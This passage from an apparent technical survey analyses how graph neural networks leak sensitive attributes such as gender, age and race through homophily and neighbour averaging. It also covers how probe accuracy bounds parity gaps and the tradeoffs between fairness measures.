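the probability that *i* shares the sensitive attribute with another person *j*, given that the two stand in some relation *r*. The indicator δ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. If *r* means "are connected", the ratio is the share of a person's friends who have the same attribute. If *r* means "have similar surroundings in the network", it measures what the researchers call structure-role homophily. In practice they judge similarity by the number of connections.

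Like ordinary homophily, the ratio means little unless it is compared with its chance level, which is the share of the whole population with that person's attribute. The definition can also cover monophily, although Yuan and colleagues do not use it that way. In the 90/10 example, the ratio is 0.5 if *r* means "are friends" and 0.82 if it means "have a friend in common".

An attack was trained on Pokec-n, Pokec-z and NBA to see how much the two forms reveal together. The attacker knew the network, everyone's other features, and the sensitive attribute of 10% of people. One GNN received the whole graph. Another received each person's immediate surroundings as a separate small graph and averaged the representations of everyone in it. The attack combined the two predictions, weighting each according to the person's estimated ratios. Because most attributes were hidden, it estimated those ratios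 from its own guesses and updated them during training.

The table shows accuracy for age, which has four classes, and AUC multiplied by 100 for the other attributes.

| Target | Own features only | Whole graph | Surroundings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Pokec-n | 54.0 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Age, Pokec-z | 56.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Region, Pokec-n | 58.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Region, Pokec-z | 57.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
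| Country, NBA | 51.3 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |

The combined attack beat the best of ten rival methods by an average of 2.9%. Its advantage over the better of its two parts was smaller, between 1.0 and 1.4 points, and for age the difference was within the variation between runs.

The "surroundings" scores are weaker evidence for leakage through position than they appear, because that GNN received the features of a person's neighbours as well as the pattern of ties among them. The AUC of 88 for home region is much more likely to come from the neighbours' features than from the number of friends a person has.

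Yuan and colleagues also prove that people with similar surroundings get similar representations, but the proof assumes that everyone has identical features, which is not true in the experiment. A cleaner test would give the model only the ties. Leakage through position is plausible, particularly for age, but its size will remain uncertain until someone runs that test.

### Why a homophily figure is a poor safety test

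LINK can recover gender from Pokec friendships about 80% of the time, even though gender homophily on Pokec is near the chance level. Homophily that low means a single friend is weak evidence of a user's gender, but the whole pattern of the user's ties can still reveal it. A company that checked only homophily would wrongly conclude that the friendships were safe to use.

Excess homophily corrects for group sizes but ignores ties that favour the other group, so it is zero even in a network of heterosexual couples. Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021) argue in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* that no single number can distinguish all the ways a graph may lack homophily. Ties may be independent of the groups, favour opposites, or join only certain pairs of groups, and an observer can learn something only in the last two cases.

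An average across users can also hide the people who are most exposed. Yuan and colleagues found that most Pokec-n users had many friends in their own age group, but some had few. Guessing those users' age group from the most common one among their friends would mislead an observer, but guessing it from their position in the network might not.

The Bail dataset's connections may still reveal race, even though its racial homophily is close to chance. A more direct check is to hide some known attributes and try to recover them with LINK, a one-hop vote and a two-hop vote. Failure would rule out only the methods tried. In Add Health, for example, the same friendships looked much safer when the direction of the nominations was ignored.

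LINK, like a vote among friends, fails if a company has deleted everyone's gender. But women in a network with monophily still tend to share friends with other women. If the outcome a model learns to predict differs by gender, the model can use this pattern of shared friends without receiving any gender labels.

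## What happens to sensitive information when a model averages over neighbours?

A GNN averages features over each person's neighbours. If men and women differ slightly in some feature, this averaging can make the two groups much easier to tell apart, even after a company has deleted everyone's gender. It can also blur a difference that was visible before. The outcome depends mainly on homophily and on how many neighbours people have.

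### Averaging a single feature

A simple example is a network with equal numbers of women and men and one feature, weekly hours of sport. Within each gender, hours are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the averages for women and men differ by δ. The best guess of a person's gender from their own hours is the gender whose average is closer. This guess is correct with probability Φ(δ/(2σ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If δ = 0.5σ, the guess is correct 60% of the time, so the feature is a weak proxy for gender.

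Now replace each person's hours with the average over their *d* neighbours, a share *h* of whom have the same gender. This changes two things:

- The difference between the groups shrinks. A woman's neighbours are a mixture of *h* women and 1 − *h* men, and a man's neighbours are the reverse, so the averages for women and men differ by only (2h − 1)δ.
- The noise shrinks too. Averaging *d* independent values divides the variance by *d*, so the standard deviation falls to σ/√d.

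The best guess is now right with probability Φ(|2h − 1|√d · δ/2σ). With 20 neighbours and h = 0.95, averaging reduces the difference only from 0.50σ to 0.45σ but cuts the standard deviation from σ to 0.22σ, so accuracy rises from 60% to 84%. With h = 0.55, the difference falls to 0.05σ, which outweighs the same cut in standard deviation, and accuracy drops to 54%.

| Homophily *h* | 5 neighbours | 20 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
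|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 63% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 84% | 99% |

Averaging makes gender easier to guess whenever

(2h − 1)²d > 1.

The break-even point is h ≈ 0.72 with five neighbours, 0.61 with 20, and 0.55 with 100. The condition does not depend on the size of δ, so in this model averaging either strengthens all proxies or weakens them all.

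The square means that strong avoidance of one's own group reveals as much about gender as strong preference for it. At *h* = 0.05, nearly all of a woman's neighbours are men, so the average of their features looks like a man's features. An observer who knows this reverses the guess and is right 84% of the time. With 20 neighbours, averaging hides gender only if *h* lies between 0.39 and 0.61.

### What the simple model leaves out

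The calculation leaves out each person's own feature, whereas a GCN includes it as one more value in the average. With 20 neighbours, including it lowers the break-even point slightly, to 0.59, and raises the accuracy of the guess at h = 0.55 from 54% to 57%. Some other GNNs, such as GraphSAGE, process a person's own features separately from the neighbours' average, so averaging cannot hide anything that was visible in the person's own record.

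The assumption that the noise is independent matters more, because friends are often alike for reasons unrelated to gender. If any two neighbours' hours have a correlation of 0.05 within each gender, 20 neighbours reduce the noise only as much as 10 independent ones would. Accuracy at h = 0.95 is then 76%.

The model also gives everyone exactly the same mixture of neighbours. In reality, the number of women among a person's 20 neighbours varies by chance, which adds noise of its own. Allowing for it changes the condition to

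(2h − 1)²d > 1 + h(1 − h)(δ/σ)².

The extra term hardly matters for a weak proxy, but it can reverse the result for a feature that already separates the groups well. Suppose δ = 4σ, so the feature alone identifies gender 98% of the time. With h = 0.7 and 20 neighbours, the simple condition holds easily (3.2 > 1), but averaging lowers accuracy to about 95%.

Finally, *h* describes the graph as a whole, and individual nodes can differ from it. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) analyses theoretically how homophily around individual nodes changes their predictions. In the example with 20 neighbours and *h* = 0.95 overall, consider a woman with only four women among her neighbours. A guess based on her neighbourhood's average is right 25% of the time, so a model that relies on these averages will usually treat her as a man.

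### A general condition

Jiang and colleagues proved a more general version of the break-even condition, for groups of any size and any number of features. Their random network has *n* people, a share *c* of whom belong to group 2. Its density, ρ, is the probability that two people chosen at random have a tie, and its homophily is *h*. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Ties form independently of one another.
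- Features in each group follow a normal distribution. The groups have different means, μ₁ and μ₂, but the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
- Features affect ties only through group membership. Two women who both like chess are no more likely to be friends than any other two women.

They measure leakage by mutual information, the amount by which knowing people's features reduces uncertainty about their group. With two equal groups it ranges from zero to one bit. It has no simple formula for this mixture of distributions, so they use an upper bound:

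I(s; X) ≤ −(1−c) ln[(1−c) + c·e^(−D₁₂)] − c ln[c + (1−c)·e^(−D₂₁)].

D₁₂ and D₂₁ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Before averaging, both equal ½(μ₁−μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁−μ₂), which for a single feature is δ²/2σ². The formula gives the result in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. In the sport example, the bound is 0.09 bits for a person's own hours. After averaging over 20 neighbours, it is 0.82 bits at h = 0.95 and 0.02 bits at h = 0.55. The true mutual information is a little over half the bound in each case, but it changes in the same direction.

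The theorem shows that averaging raises the bound if

(ν₁ − ν₂)² · min(ζ₁, ζ₂) > 1.

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the expected numbers of people in the average for a member of group 1 and of group 2, counting the person themselves. The share of group 1 in that average is ν₁ for a member of group 1 and ν₂ for a member of group 2. Averaging therefore multiplies the difference in means by ν₁ − ν₂. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, a same-group pair has a tie with probability *p*, and a mixed pair has one with probability *q*, then

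ζ₁ = (n₁−1)p + 1 + n₂q,  ν₁ = [(n₁−1)p + 1]/ζ₁,

ζ₂ = (n₂−1)p + 1 + n₁q,  ν₂ = n₁q/ζ₂.

With equal groups and no self-edge, ν₁ is *h*, ν₂ is 1 − *h*, and both ζ's equal *d*, which again gives (2h − 1)²d > 1.

These definitions follow the proof because the main text of the 2022 preprint labels the groups inconsistently. The published version, *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023), omits the theorem. The proof does not account for chance variation in the mixture of neighbours, so the condition can fail for features that separate the groups strongly, as in the example with δ = 4σ. The condition is a good approximation for weak proxies.

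### Density, size and balance

Jiang and colleagues conclude that averaging adds more bias in denser networks, in larger ones, and in those with more balanced groups. Density (ρ) and size (n) both matter because people have about ρn neighbours on average, so increasing either one raises that average. The effect of size depends on density staying fixed. If a social network doubles its membership and people keep the same number of friends, density halves and the condition does not change.

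The homophily expected by chance depends on the sizes of the groups. Homophily of 82% is far above chance if the two groups are equal in size, but no better than chance if one group makes up 90% of the population. In the second case, members of both groups have 90% of their neighbours in the larger group, so averaging over neighbours removes almost all of the difference between the groups.

Simulations agreed with the theorem. Jiang and colleagues generated networks, typically with 10,000 people and about ten neighbours each, and gave everyone two features whose means differed between the groups. Averaging generally changed the parity gap more when homophily was higher, and when networks had more people, higher density and more balanced groups. The pattern was similar when they made one feature noisier than the other, but they did not test features that influence who is connected to whom.

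We can estimate roughly where averaging should increase leakage by putting the standard datasets' homophily figures and edge counts into the condition. The left-hand side is about 14 for Pokec-z, 7 for German and 3 for Credit, all above the threshold of 1. For Bail it is about 0.2, so averaging should make race harder to recover from the features. The estimates for German, Credit and Bail are less reliable because edges in those graphs join similar records, which violates the assumption that features affect ties only through group membership.

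### Does averaging push the groups apart?

Jiang and colleagues show that averaging over neighbours adds bias only if homophily is high enough. Many papers describe averaging as if it always added bias, a kind of reasoning Jiang and colleagues call a common belief. For example, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023) write in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* that averaging smooths the representations of connected people, "further segregating the representations of nodes in different sensitive groups".

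In this derivation, |2h − 1| is never more than 1, so averaging moves the group means closer together or, at best, leaves the distance between them unchanged. The groups become easier to distinguish only when the spread within each group shrinks by a larger factor than that distance. A later layer can then multiply the averaged feature by a large weight, which restores the original distance between the means while keeping most of the reduction in noise.

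Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, reach the stronger conclusion that averaging can amplify bias whenever a person's neighbours are unbalanced between the groups. They use a different measure, which treats bias as larger the closer people are to their own group's centre. In the sport example at h = 0.55, averaging brings people much closer to their group's centre, so this measure would show a large increase in bias, even though gender becomes harder to guess because the two centres almost coincide. Distance to one's own group's centre is a poor indicator of leakage unless one also considers the distance to the other group's centre.

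Their experiment on Pokec-z is more informative. They trained an MLP and a GCN of the same size to predict users' field of work without giving either model the region, then used a classifier to predict region from the output of each model's first layer. With the MLP, the classifier assigned everyone to the larger region, but with the GCN it was much better at recognising users in the smaller region whose neighbours mostly lived there too. One would expect this with 95% homophily and about 26 friends per user.

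### Features that become proxies

Averaging over neighbours can change which features correlate most with gender, so a company that tries to prevent the leak by deleting the most correlated features beforehand might miss some that reveal more after averaging. If neighbours' values were independent for every feature, all the correlations would rise or fall together and the ranking would stay the same. In practice, friends resemble each other more in some features than in others.

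Suppose income differs between men and women by 0.5σ and hours of sleep by 0.3σ. Friends tend to have similar incomes, with a correlation of 0.3 within each gender, but their hours of sleep are unrelated. With 20 neighbours and h = 0.95:

| Feature | Correlation with gender before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Sleep | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Sleep starts out as the weaker proxy and becomes the stronger one, because averaging removes much more of its noise.

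Even a feature that is uncorrelated with a sensitive attribute can become a proxy for it after averaging over neighbours. Suppose half of women and half of men play chess, so knowing whether someone plays doesn't help predict their gender. Among women, players have 30 friends each and non-players have 10, while all men have 20. As a result, 75% of friendships with women are with players. At h = 0.95, an average of 74% of a woman's friends play chess, compared with 51% of a man's. Checking the original table can't reveal this difference, because it arises from features and ties together.

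Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, calculated each feature's correlation with the sensitive attribute before and after rounds of averaging over the graph in the German and Credit datasets. In German, the correlation with gender changed considerably for two of the eight features they plotted, and one feature that was originally almost unrelated to gender became highly correlated with it. In Credit, the correlations with age hardly changed.

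They then tested whether the change matters for predictions. They ranked the features by correlation before averaging and again after it, masked the top four on each list, and trained three kinds of model on the rest. One was the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them. The table gives the parity gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | No masking | Top four before averaging masked | Top four after averaging masked |
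|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 35.17 | 11.39 | 8.29 |
| German, GIN | 13.56 | 3.01 | 1.46 |
| German, MLP | 29.26 | 8.25 | 6.58 |
| Credit, GCN | 12.86 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Credit, GIN | 14.48 | 14.29 | 13.96 |
| Credit, MLP | 11.85 | 11.50 | 11.50 |

Part of the large drop on the German dataset when features are masked comes from deleting gender itself, rather than its proxies. The unmasked data still include gender, which necessarily tops the original ranking, so the first masked column combines the effect of deleting gender with that of deleting three other features. The relevant comparison for averaging is between the two masked columns. For the GCN, using the later ranking reduces the gap by another 3.1 points and lowers AUC by about one point.

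Wang and colleagues conclude from this that anyone choosing features to mask should consider the effect of averaging. Their results support that advice only weakly. The MLP's gap also fell, from 8.25 to 6.58, even though an MLP never averages over neighbours. At least part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps because the later ranking happened to pick better proxies in the original table. German has only 1,000 clients, and the unmasked GCN's gap had a standard deviation of 7.27 points between runs, so a difference of three points could also be partly chance. The opportunity gap for the GIN on German even rose with the later ranking, from 1.72 to 2.67 points.

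In the Credit dataset, the two rankings gave identical results for the GCN and the MLP, as expected when averaging barely changes the correlations. Masking the four of 13 features chosen for their correlation with age lowered the GCN's parity gap by less than a point, so the remaining features were enough to produce almost the same disparity.

The right features to mask also depend on how a model combines neighbours, so a list made for a GCN may not suit a GIN. Wang and colleagues therefore built FairVGNN, a method that learns during training which features to mask.

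### Repeated averaging

A GNN with two layers averages twice. In a network where people of the same gender all have the same preferences, the second round multiplies the difference in means by 2h − 1 again. It also reduces the noise further, because each person now receives information from friends of friends, and there can be nearly 400 of them if everyone has 20 neighbours. If neighbours share few of these friends, a second round at h = 0.95 raises the accuracy of guessing gender from 84% to over 99%. At h = 0.55, accuracy remains below the 60% that a person's own feature gives.

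In large, sparse stochastic block models with two equal groups, (2h − 1)²d also determines whether any method can recover the groups from ties alone better than by guessing. Some methods can once it exceeds 1, and none can below that. So a single round of averaging starts to strengthen proxies at the same level of homophily at which the ties themselves start to reveal the groups.

Under monophily, a second round of averaging can restore a difference that the first removed. In the earlier 90/10 example, where women and men have the same average proportion of female friends, the first round removes the entire difference in hours of sport between them. The second restores 64% of it, because people share a gender with 82% of their friends' friends.

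Weaker monophily can also have a noticeable effect. Suppose everyone has 75 friends, friends' preferences are independent, and homophily and monophily are about as strong as at Amherst. Guesses of gender based on a person's own hours are right 60% of the time. Accuracy falls to 53% after one round of averaging but rises to about 75% after two, so an auditor who tested only the first layer would wrongly conclude that averaging had made the data safer.

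Adding layers eventually stops increasing the leak, because after many rounds everyone receives information from much the same people and all representations become nearly identical, a problem known as over-smoothing. But sensitive information may be among the last to disappear. If the network's main division is between the two groups, each round shrinks the difference between them more slowly than it shrinks other differences between people, and a later layer can magnify what remains.

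Engineers sometimes add or remove edges to prevent over-smoothing and to help information travel between distant parts of a network. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Graph Learning via Fairness-Constrained Rewiring* (Wang, Fesser and Weber, 2026) found that standard methods for doing this reinforce existing biases in the network's structure, and that they increase accuracy but reduce fairness.

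### Hubs and triangles

If homophily were all that mattered, every same-group tie would contribute equally to the leak. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, argue that some contribute more. Leaving out nonlinear steps, a network with *L* layers computes approximately

Z = ÃᴸXW,

where *W* combines the learned weights. The influence of one person's features on another's representation then depends on the number and strength of the paths of length *L* between them. Hubs, people with unusually many ties, take part in many averages and can spread group-related information widely. Triangles, in which two friends share a third friend, create extra paths within a close circle, so the same information can circulate and reinforce itself.

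The argument about hubs is plausible, but the GCN's weighting weakens it. Because the GCN divides by the square root of each neighbour's number of edges, a hub with 399 friends has only a quarter as much influence on each of them as someone with 24 friends has on each of theirs. The hub reaches almost 17 times as many people, so its total influence is still about four times as large. But it passes much the same information to all its friends, which helps to distinguish women from men only if those friends are mostly of one gender.

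Triangles keep averages within the group, since a friend's friends are often one's own friends. But they also reduce the number of different people in the second average, so it removes less noise. In the sport example with h = 0.95, a second round raised accuracy from 84% to over 99% when friends of friends rarely overlapped. If a person's 20 friends all know one another and few people outside the circle, the second round averages over the same people again, which adds no new evidence about their gender, and accuracy stays near 84%.

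Lu and colleagues tested their idea with SF-GNN, a filter that weakens or drops same-group edges that touch a hub or belong to a triangle. They set the hub cutoff between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the number of ties, so around half of all people counted as hubs. Most edges in a typical network would touch at least one hub, so the experiment comes close to filtering same-group edges in general.

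The NBA results fit the argument that hubs and triangles matter beyond homophily. The parity gap was 2.3 points with the full filter, 4.4 when the filter targeted all same-group edges, and 7.4 when it removed the same number of edges at random. On German, Credit and Income (a graph built from US census records, with race as the sensitive attribute), the full filter left a larger gap than either alternative. On Pokec-n, all three gaps were between 1.06 and 1.19 points. All the versions also trained the model with a direct penalty on the parity gap, which probably hid much of any difference made by the choice of edges. The evidence for the argument comes mainly from NBA, the smallest of the five datasets, with 403 players.

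## When does recoverable information lead to unequal predictions?

Averaging over neighbours can make gender easier to recover from a model's representations, but the model's predictions may still not depend on it. Suppose each representation has two numbers, one that is 1 for women and 0 for men, and another that depends only on income, which has the same distribution for both groups. A probe can identify everyone's gender from the first number, but if the classifier gives that number a weight of zero, the parity gap is zero.

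A feature that reveals much less about gender can cause a larger gap. In the earlier example, 60% of women and 40% of men list a hobby. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men in the training data have a positive label, and the hobby is unrelated to the label within each gender. Then 54% of the people who list the hobby have a positive label, compared with 46% of everyone else. A model trained to maximise accuracy using only this feature will give a positive prediction to everyone who lists the hobby and a negative one to everyone else, which produces a parity gap of 20 points. If positive labels were equally common among women and men, using the hobby would not improve the model's accuracy.

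Zhang, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks* (2024) that homophily in a graph makes it easy for a model to treat group membership as a sign of the label.

Chest X-ray models provide examples of recoverable information both with and without unequal predictions. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on representations from RAD-DINO, an image model for radiology, and measured how often they classified sick patients as healthy. On CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays, a probe recovered sex almost perfectly (an AUC of 1.00 after rounding), but this error rate hardly differed between men and women. Race was harder to recover (an AUC of 0.78), yet the error rate was 10.6 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. On another collection, the difference between women and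 men ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 points.

Removing information can show whether a model uses it. Askari and Golnari removed the information about age, sex and race that linear models can pick up, then retrained the classifiers. With BiomedCLIP, another image model, the excess rate of missed disease among patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. The original classifiers therefore relied on something that correlates with age, though it may not have been age itself, because the removal could also have deleted signs of disease that are more common at some ages.

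### How large a gap a leak allows

Anyone who sees a model's predictions can use them to guess people's gender, and the parity gap determines how well this works. Let p_w and p_m be the shares of women and men who get a positive prediction, and suppose p_w is at least as large as p_m. Guess "woman" for every positive prediction and "man" for every negative one. The guess is right for a share p_w of women and 1 − p_m of men. The average of these two shares is the balanced accuracy, *B*:

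B = ½(p_w + 1 − p_m), so p_w − p_m = 2B − 1.

If men get more positive predictions, swapping the guesses gives the same formula, so *B* is always at least one half. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of men and 36% of women. Guessing "man" for everyone it approved and "woman" for everyone it rejected is right for 60% of men and 64% of women, so *B* is 62% and the gap in approval rates is 24 points.

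The model computes its prediction from the representation, so guessing from the prediction is just one way of guessing from the representation. The best possible probe does at least as well. If its balanced accuracy is B*, then

ΔSP ≤ 2B* − 1,

as Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, prove. A best balanced accuracy of 0.6 allows a gap of at most 0.2, or 20 points, whatever classifier someone trains on the representation. If B* is 0.5, there can be no gap. If it is 1, the gap can be anything from zero to 100 points. The hobby model reaches its cap, while the classifier that ignores the gender number stays as far below its cap as possible.

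In the Credit dataset, always guessing the larger age group gives an ordinary accuracy of 91% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

The formula can be used to calculate how averaging affects outcomes in the earlier example about hours of sport. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to anyone above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Using the same cutoff to guess gender gives the right answer 60% of the time from a person's own hours and 84% of the time after averaging over 20 neighbours with 95% homophily. Accuracy is the same for both genders, so the parity gap rises from about 20 points to about 68. With 55% homophily, averaging would instead reduce the gap from about 20 points to less than 10.

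A different cutoff can produce a much smaller parity gap from the same leaked information. If the cutoff is so high that only about 1% of people get a positive prediction, the gap after averaging at 95% homophily is about two percentage points, but almost everyone with a positive prediction is of the same gender. The parity gap can therefore look harmless when positive predictions are rare, as with a job that has few openings.

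Studies often report AUC instead of balanced accuracy. The best possible probe's balanced accuracy is never higher than its AUC, so 2 × AUC − 1 is also a valid but looser cap for that probe. The table applies this cap to results from Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026). *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* trained ordinary models on five tabular benchmarks and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half the positive cases from one group to make the label rates differ more. For each task, it trained five probes and reported the highest AUC.

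| Task | Highest probe AUC | Cap from that AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (X-ray) | 0.98 | 96 points | 15 points |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.98 | 96 | 13 |
| Adult | 0.93 | 86 | 40 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.79 | 58 | 43 |
| Dutch | 0.77 | 54 | 30 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 36 | 21 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 26 | 7 |

The two X-ray tasks leak the most information about the sensitive attribute, but their prediction gaps between groups are smaller than those in four of the five tabular tasks. The amount of leakage limits how large the gap can be, but is a poor predictor of its actual size.

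### Why a failed probe is no guarantee

The cap depends on the best possible probe, but researchers can only test the probes they have trained. A trained probe's score is a lower bound on how recoverable the attribute is. If that probe fails, a better one may still succeed, so the true cap may be much higher than the score suggests.

The X-ray experiment shows how large the error can be. After Askari and Golnari removed the linear information from RAD-DINO's representations, a linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.68, while a small neural network reached 0.99. Applying the formula to the linear probe would suggest a cap of about 37 points, but the network's result implies that the true cap is at least 89. *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025) measures leakage from node representations with a simple classifier such as logistic regression, which could miss nonlinear information.

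A linear probe is more useful if the final classifier is linear too. The highest balanced accuracy that any linear rule achieves when predicting the sensitive attribute limits the gap in predictions between groups for every linear classifier on the same representations. But logistic regression may not find the best linear rule, and the limit no longer applies if someone later trains a nonlinear model.

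*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by allowing only a limited number of representations. Suppose there are three, and women fall into them in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and men in the proportions 30%, 30% and 40%. The best probe guesses the group with the larger proportion in each, so its balanced accuracy is half of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.6. No classifier using these representations can then have a parity gap above 20 percentage points. With real data the proportions are estimates, so the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval for B*. An ordinary neural network can produce a different representation for every person, which makes this counting impossible.

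### Group averages and the spread around them

The balanced-accuracy cap applies to any model but reveals little about what in the representations creates the gap. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) derives bounds from two properties of a GNN's final representations: the distance δ between the groups' average representations, and the spread of each group's representations around its own average, described by the covariance matrices C₀ and C₁.

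For node classification with two classes, the model multiplies a representation by a matrix of weights, *W*, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If p̄₀ and p̄₁ are the two groups' average probabilities of a positive label, then

|p̄₀ − p̄₁| ≤ (1/(2√2)) · [‖W‖δ + 2 max(√tr(WC₀Wᵀ), √tr(WC₁Wᵀ))].

‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a distance, and tr(WC₀Wᵀ) is the total variance of the scores within group 0. The proof compares each group's average probability with the probability the model would give to that group's average representation. These differ because the conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear, and the spread term bounds the difference. The δ term bounds the difference between the probabilities at the two groups' average representations.

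Two groups with the same average score can still receive unequal predictions. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 1, while half of group B have a score of −4 and half have a score of 6, so B's average is also 1. The sigmoid function turns scores of 1, −4 and 6 into probabilities of 73%, 2% and nearly 100%. The average probability is therefore 73% in A but 51% in B. With a cutoff at 50%, everyone in A gets a positive prediction but only half of B do, so the parity gap is 50 percentage points.

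In link prediction, the model estimates whether two people have a tie, as when a social network suggests friends. The gap is the difference between the average probability for pairs from the same group and for pairs from different groups. With two groups of equal size, it is at most

(Q‖Σ‖/4) · (δ + 2√tr(C₀) + 2√tr(C₁)),

where *Q* is the largest length that any representation can have and Σ is the matrix the model uses to compare two representations. For more than two groups, the bound has 2δ in place of δ and weights each group's spread according to its size.

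In node regression, the model predicts a number, such as income, as a linear function of the representation. A group's average prediction is therefore the prediction for its average representation, and spread around that average has no effect. The gap between the groups' average predictions is exactly |W(μ₀ − μ₁)|, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average representations, which is at most ‖W‖δ. In the example with scores of 1, −4 and 6, both groups would have an average prediction of 1.

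Kariotakis and Konar's experiments are consistent with this difference. When their method forced the groups' average representations to be equal, the gap in average predictions was zero on all three regression datasets, but a parity gap of between 0.2 and 3.5 points remained on four classification datasets. Equal average predictions would not guarantee equal decisions either. If a lender approves everyone whose predicted income exceeds some amount, each group's approval rate also depends on how spread out its predictions are.

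The classification bound is similarly limited because it covers average probabilities, not final yes-or-no predictions. If every woman has a predicted probability of 51% and every man 49%, the averages differ by two points, but a 50% cutoff gives every woman a yes and every man a no, which is a parity gap of 100 points. Kariotakis and Konar measure parity gaps in yes-or-no predictions in their classification experiments, so the bound does not strictly apply to those gaps.

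Spread within groups, which they describe as a source of bias, is harmful only in certain circumstances. If both groups have the same distribution of representations, the gap is zero however wide that distribution is. Reducing the spread can widen the gap if the groups' averages still differ. In the sport example at 95% homophily, averaging over neighbours shrinks both δ and the spread, so the bound falls for any fixed weights, but the midpoint classifier's parity gap rises from 20 to 68 points.

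*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound on the gap in average scores between groups, for any classifier that is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities. The bound is based on the statistical dependence between representations and groups, and on the number of dimensions the classifier uses. It can be very loose when one group is small, because it contains a factor that can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share. That maximum is 2.8 for two equal groups but about 16 for the age groups in Credit.

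### When true labels differ between groups

A model can also have a parity gap because its predictions are right, as the lender with perfect foresight did. Removing such a gap requires mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if the parity gap is zero, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their label rates:

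e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

Here e₀ and e₁ are the two groups' error rates, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group whose true label is positive. The bound holds because a group's share of positive predictions can differ from its share of positive labels only through errors. If the parity gap ΔSP is not zero, the same reasoning gives e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − ΔSP.

In the Twitter data, the label rates for men and women differ by about 34 points. A model with no parity gap would therefore have an error rate of at least 17% for at least one of the two groups. With the GCN's gap of 25 points, the two error rates must add up to at least nine points. The theorem does not determine how the errors are divided between the groups. If they fall mainly on a small group, overall accuracy may barely change.

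Equal error rates produce a parity gap when label rates differ. Suppose a lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, regardless of gender. If 60% of men and 40% of women would repay, it approves 52% of men and 38% of women. The 14-point gap is the difference in approval rates between those who would repay and those who would not (0.70) multiplied by the difference in repayment rates between men and women (0.20). It disappears only if men and women repay at the same rate or the lender approves those who would repay and those who would not at the same rate.

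The parity and opportunity gaps can still both be zero, because the opportunity gap considers only people with a positive label. Among the original 200 applicants, suppose the lender approves 45 of the 60 men and 30 of the 40 women who would repay, which is 75% of each group. If it also approves five men and 20 women who would not repay, each sex has 50 approvals and both gaps are zero. But the lender has then approved 33% of the women who would not repay and only 12.5% of the men who would not. Researchers who want to detect this difference use equalised odds, which requires equal approval rates among people with positive labels and also among people with negative labels.

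Madras and colleagues adapt the probe argument to these measures by giving the probe each person's true label as well as the representation. For the opportunity gap, the relevant figure is the probe's balanced accuracy in guessing the group among people with positive labels only. A probe that isn't given the labels can miss this kind of leak completely.

On the Dutch benchmark, Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that change the representations. One makes the groups' representations as similar as possible overall, and the other does so separately among people with the same label.

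| Training on Dutch | Probe AUC, overall | Probe AUC, same label | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.77 | 30 points | 5 points | 0.90 |
| Similar overall | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1 | 31 | 0.71 |
| Similar within each label | 0.68 | 0.56 | 27 | 3 | 0.89 |

Making the groups similar overall almost eliminated the parity gap but greatly increased the equalised-odds gap. On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, however, the same approach reduced both gaps. A model that starts with two large gaps can reduce both for a while, though it cannot eliminate both and remain informative. Zhang and colleagues penalise both kinds of inequality when training a GNN, but if label rates differ, these penalties can at best produce a compromise between the two.

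### Which gap matters?

Researchers disagree about which gap to reduce. Parikh and colleagues argue that making the groups' representations similar overall removes information a model needs. If a disease is more common among women, a model that diagnoses it equally often in both sexes must miss some sick women or wrongly diagnose some healthy men. On the Dutch dataset, this approach also widened the difference between the groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 27 to 63 percentage points.

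They also found that error rates are more stable when populations change. They trained models on data with equal label rates, then tested them on data in which one group had far fewer positive labels. In the models with similar representations overall, the parity gap grew from two points to 19. In the models with similar representations within each label, the equalised-odds gap stayed small, moving from five points to three.

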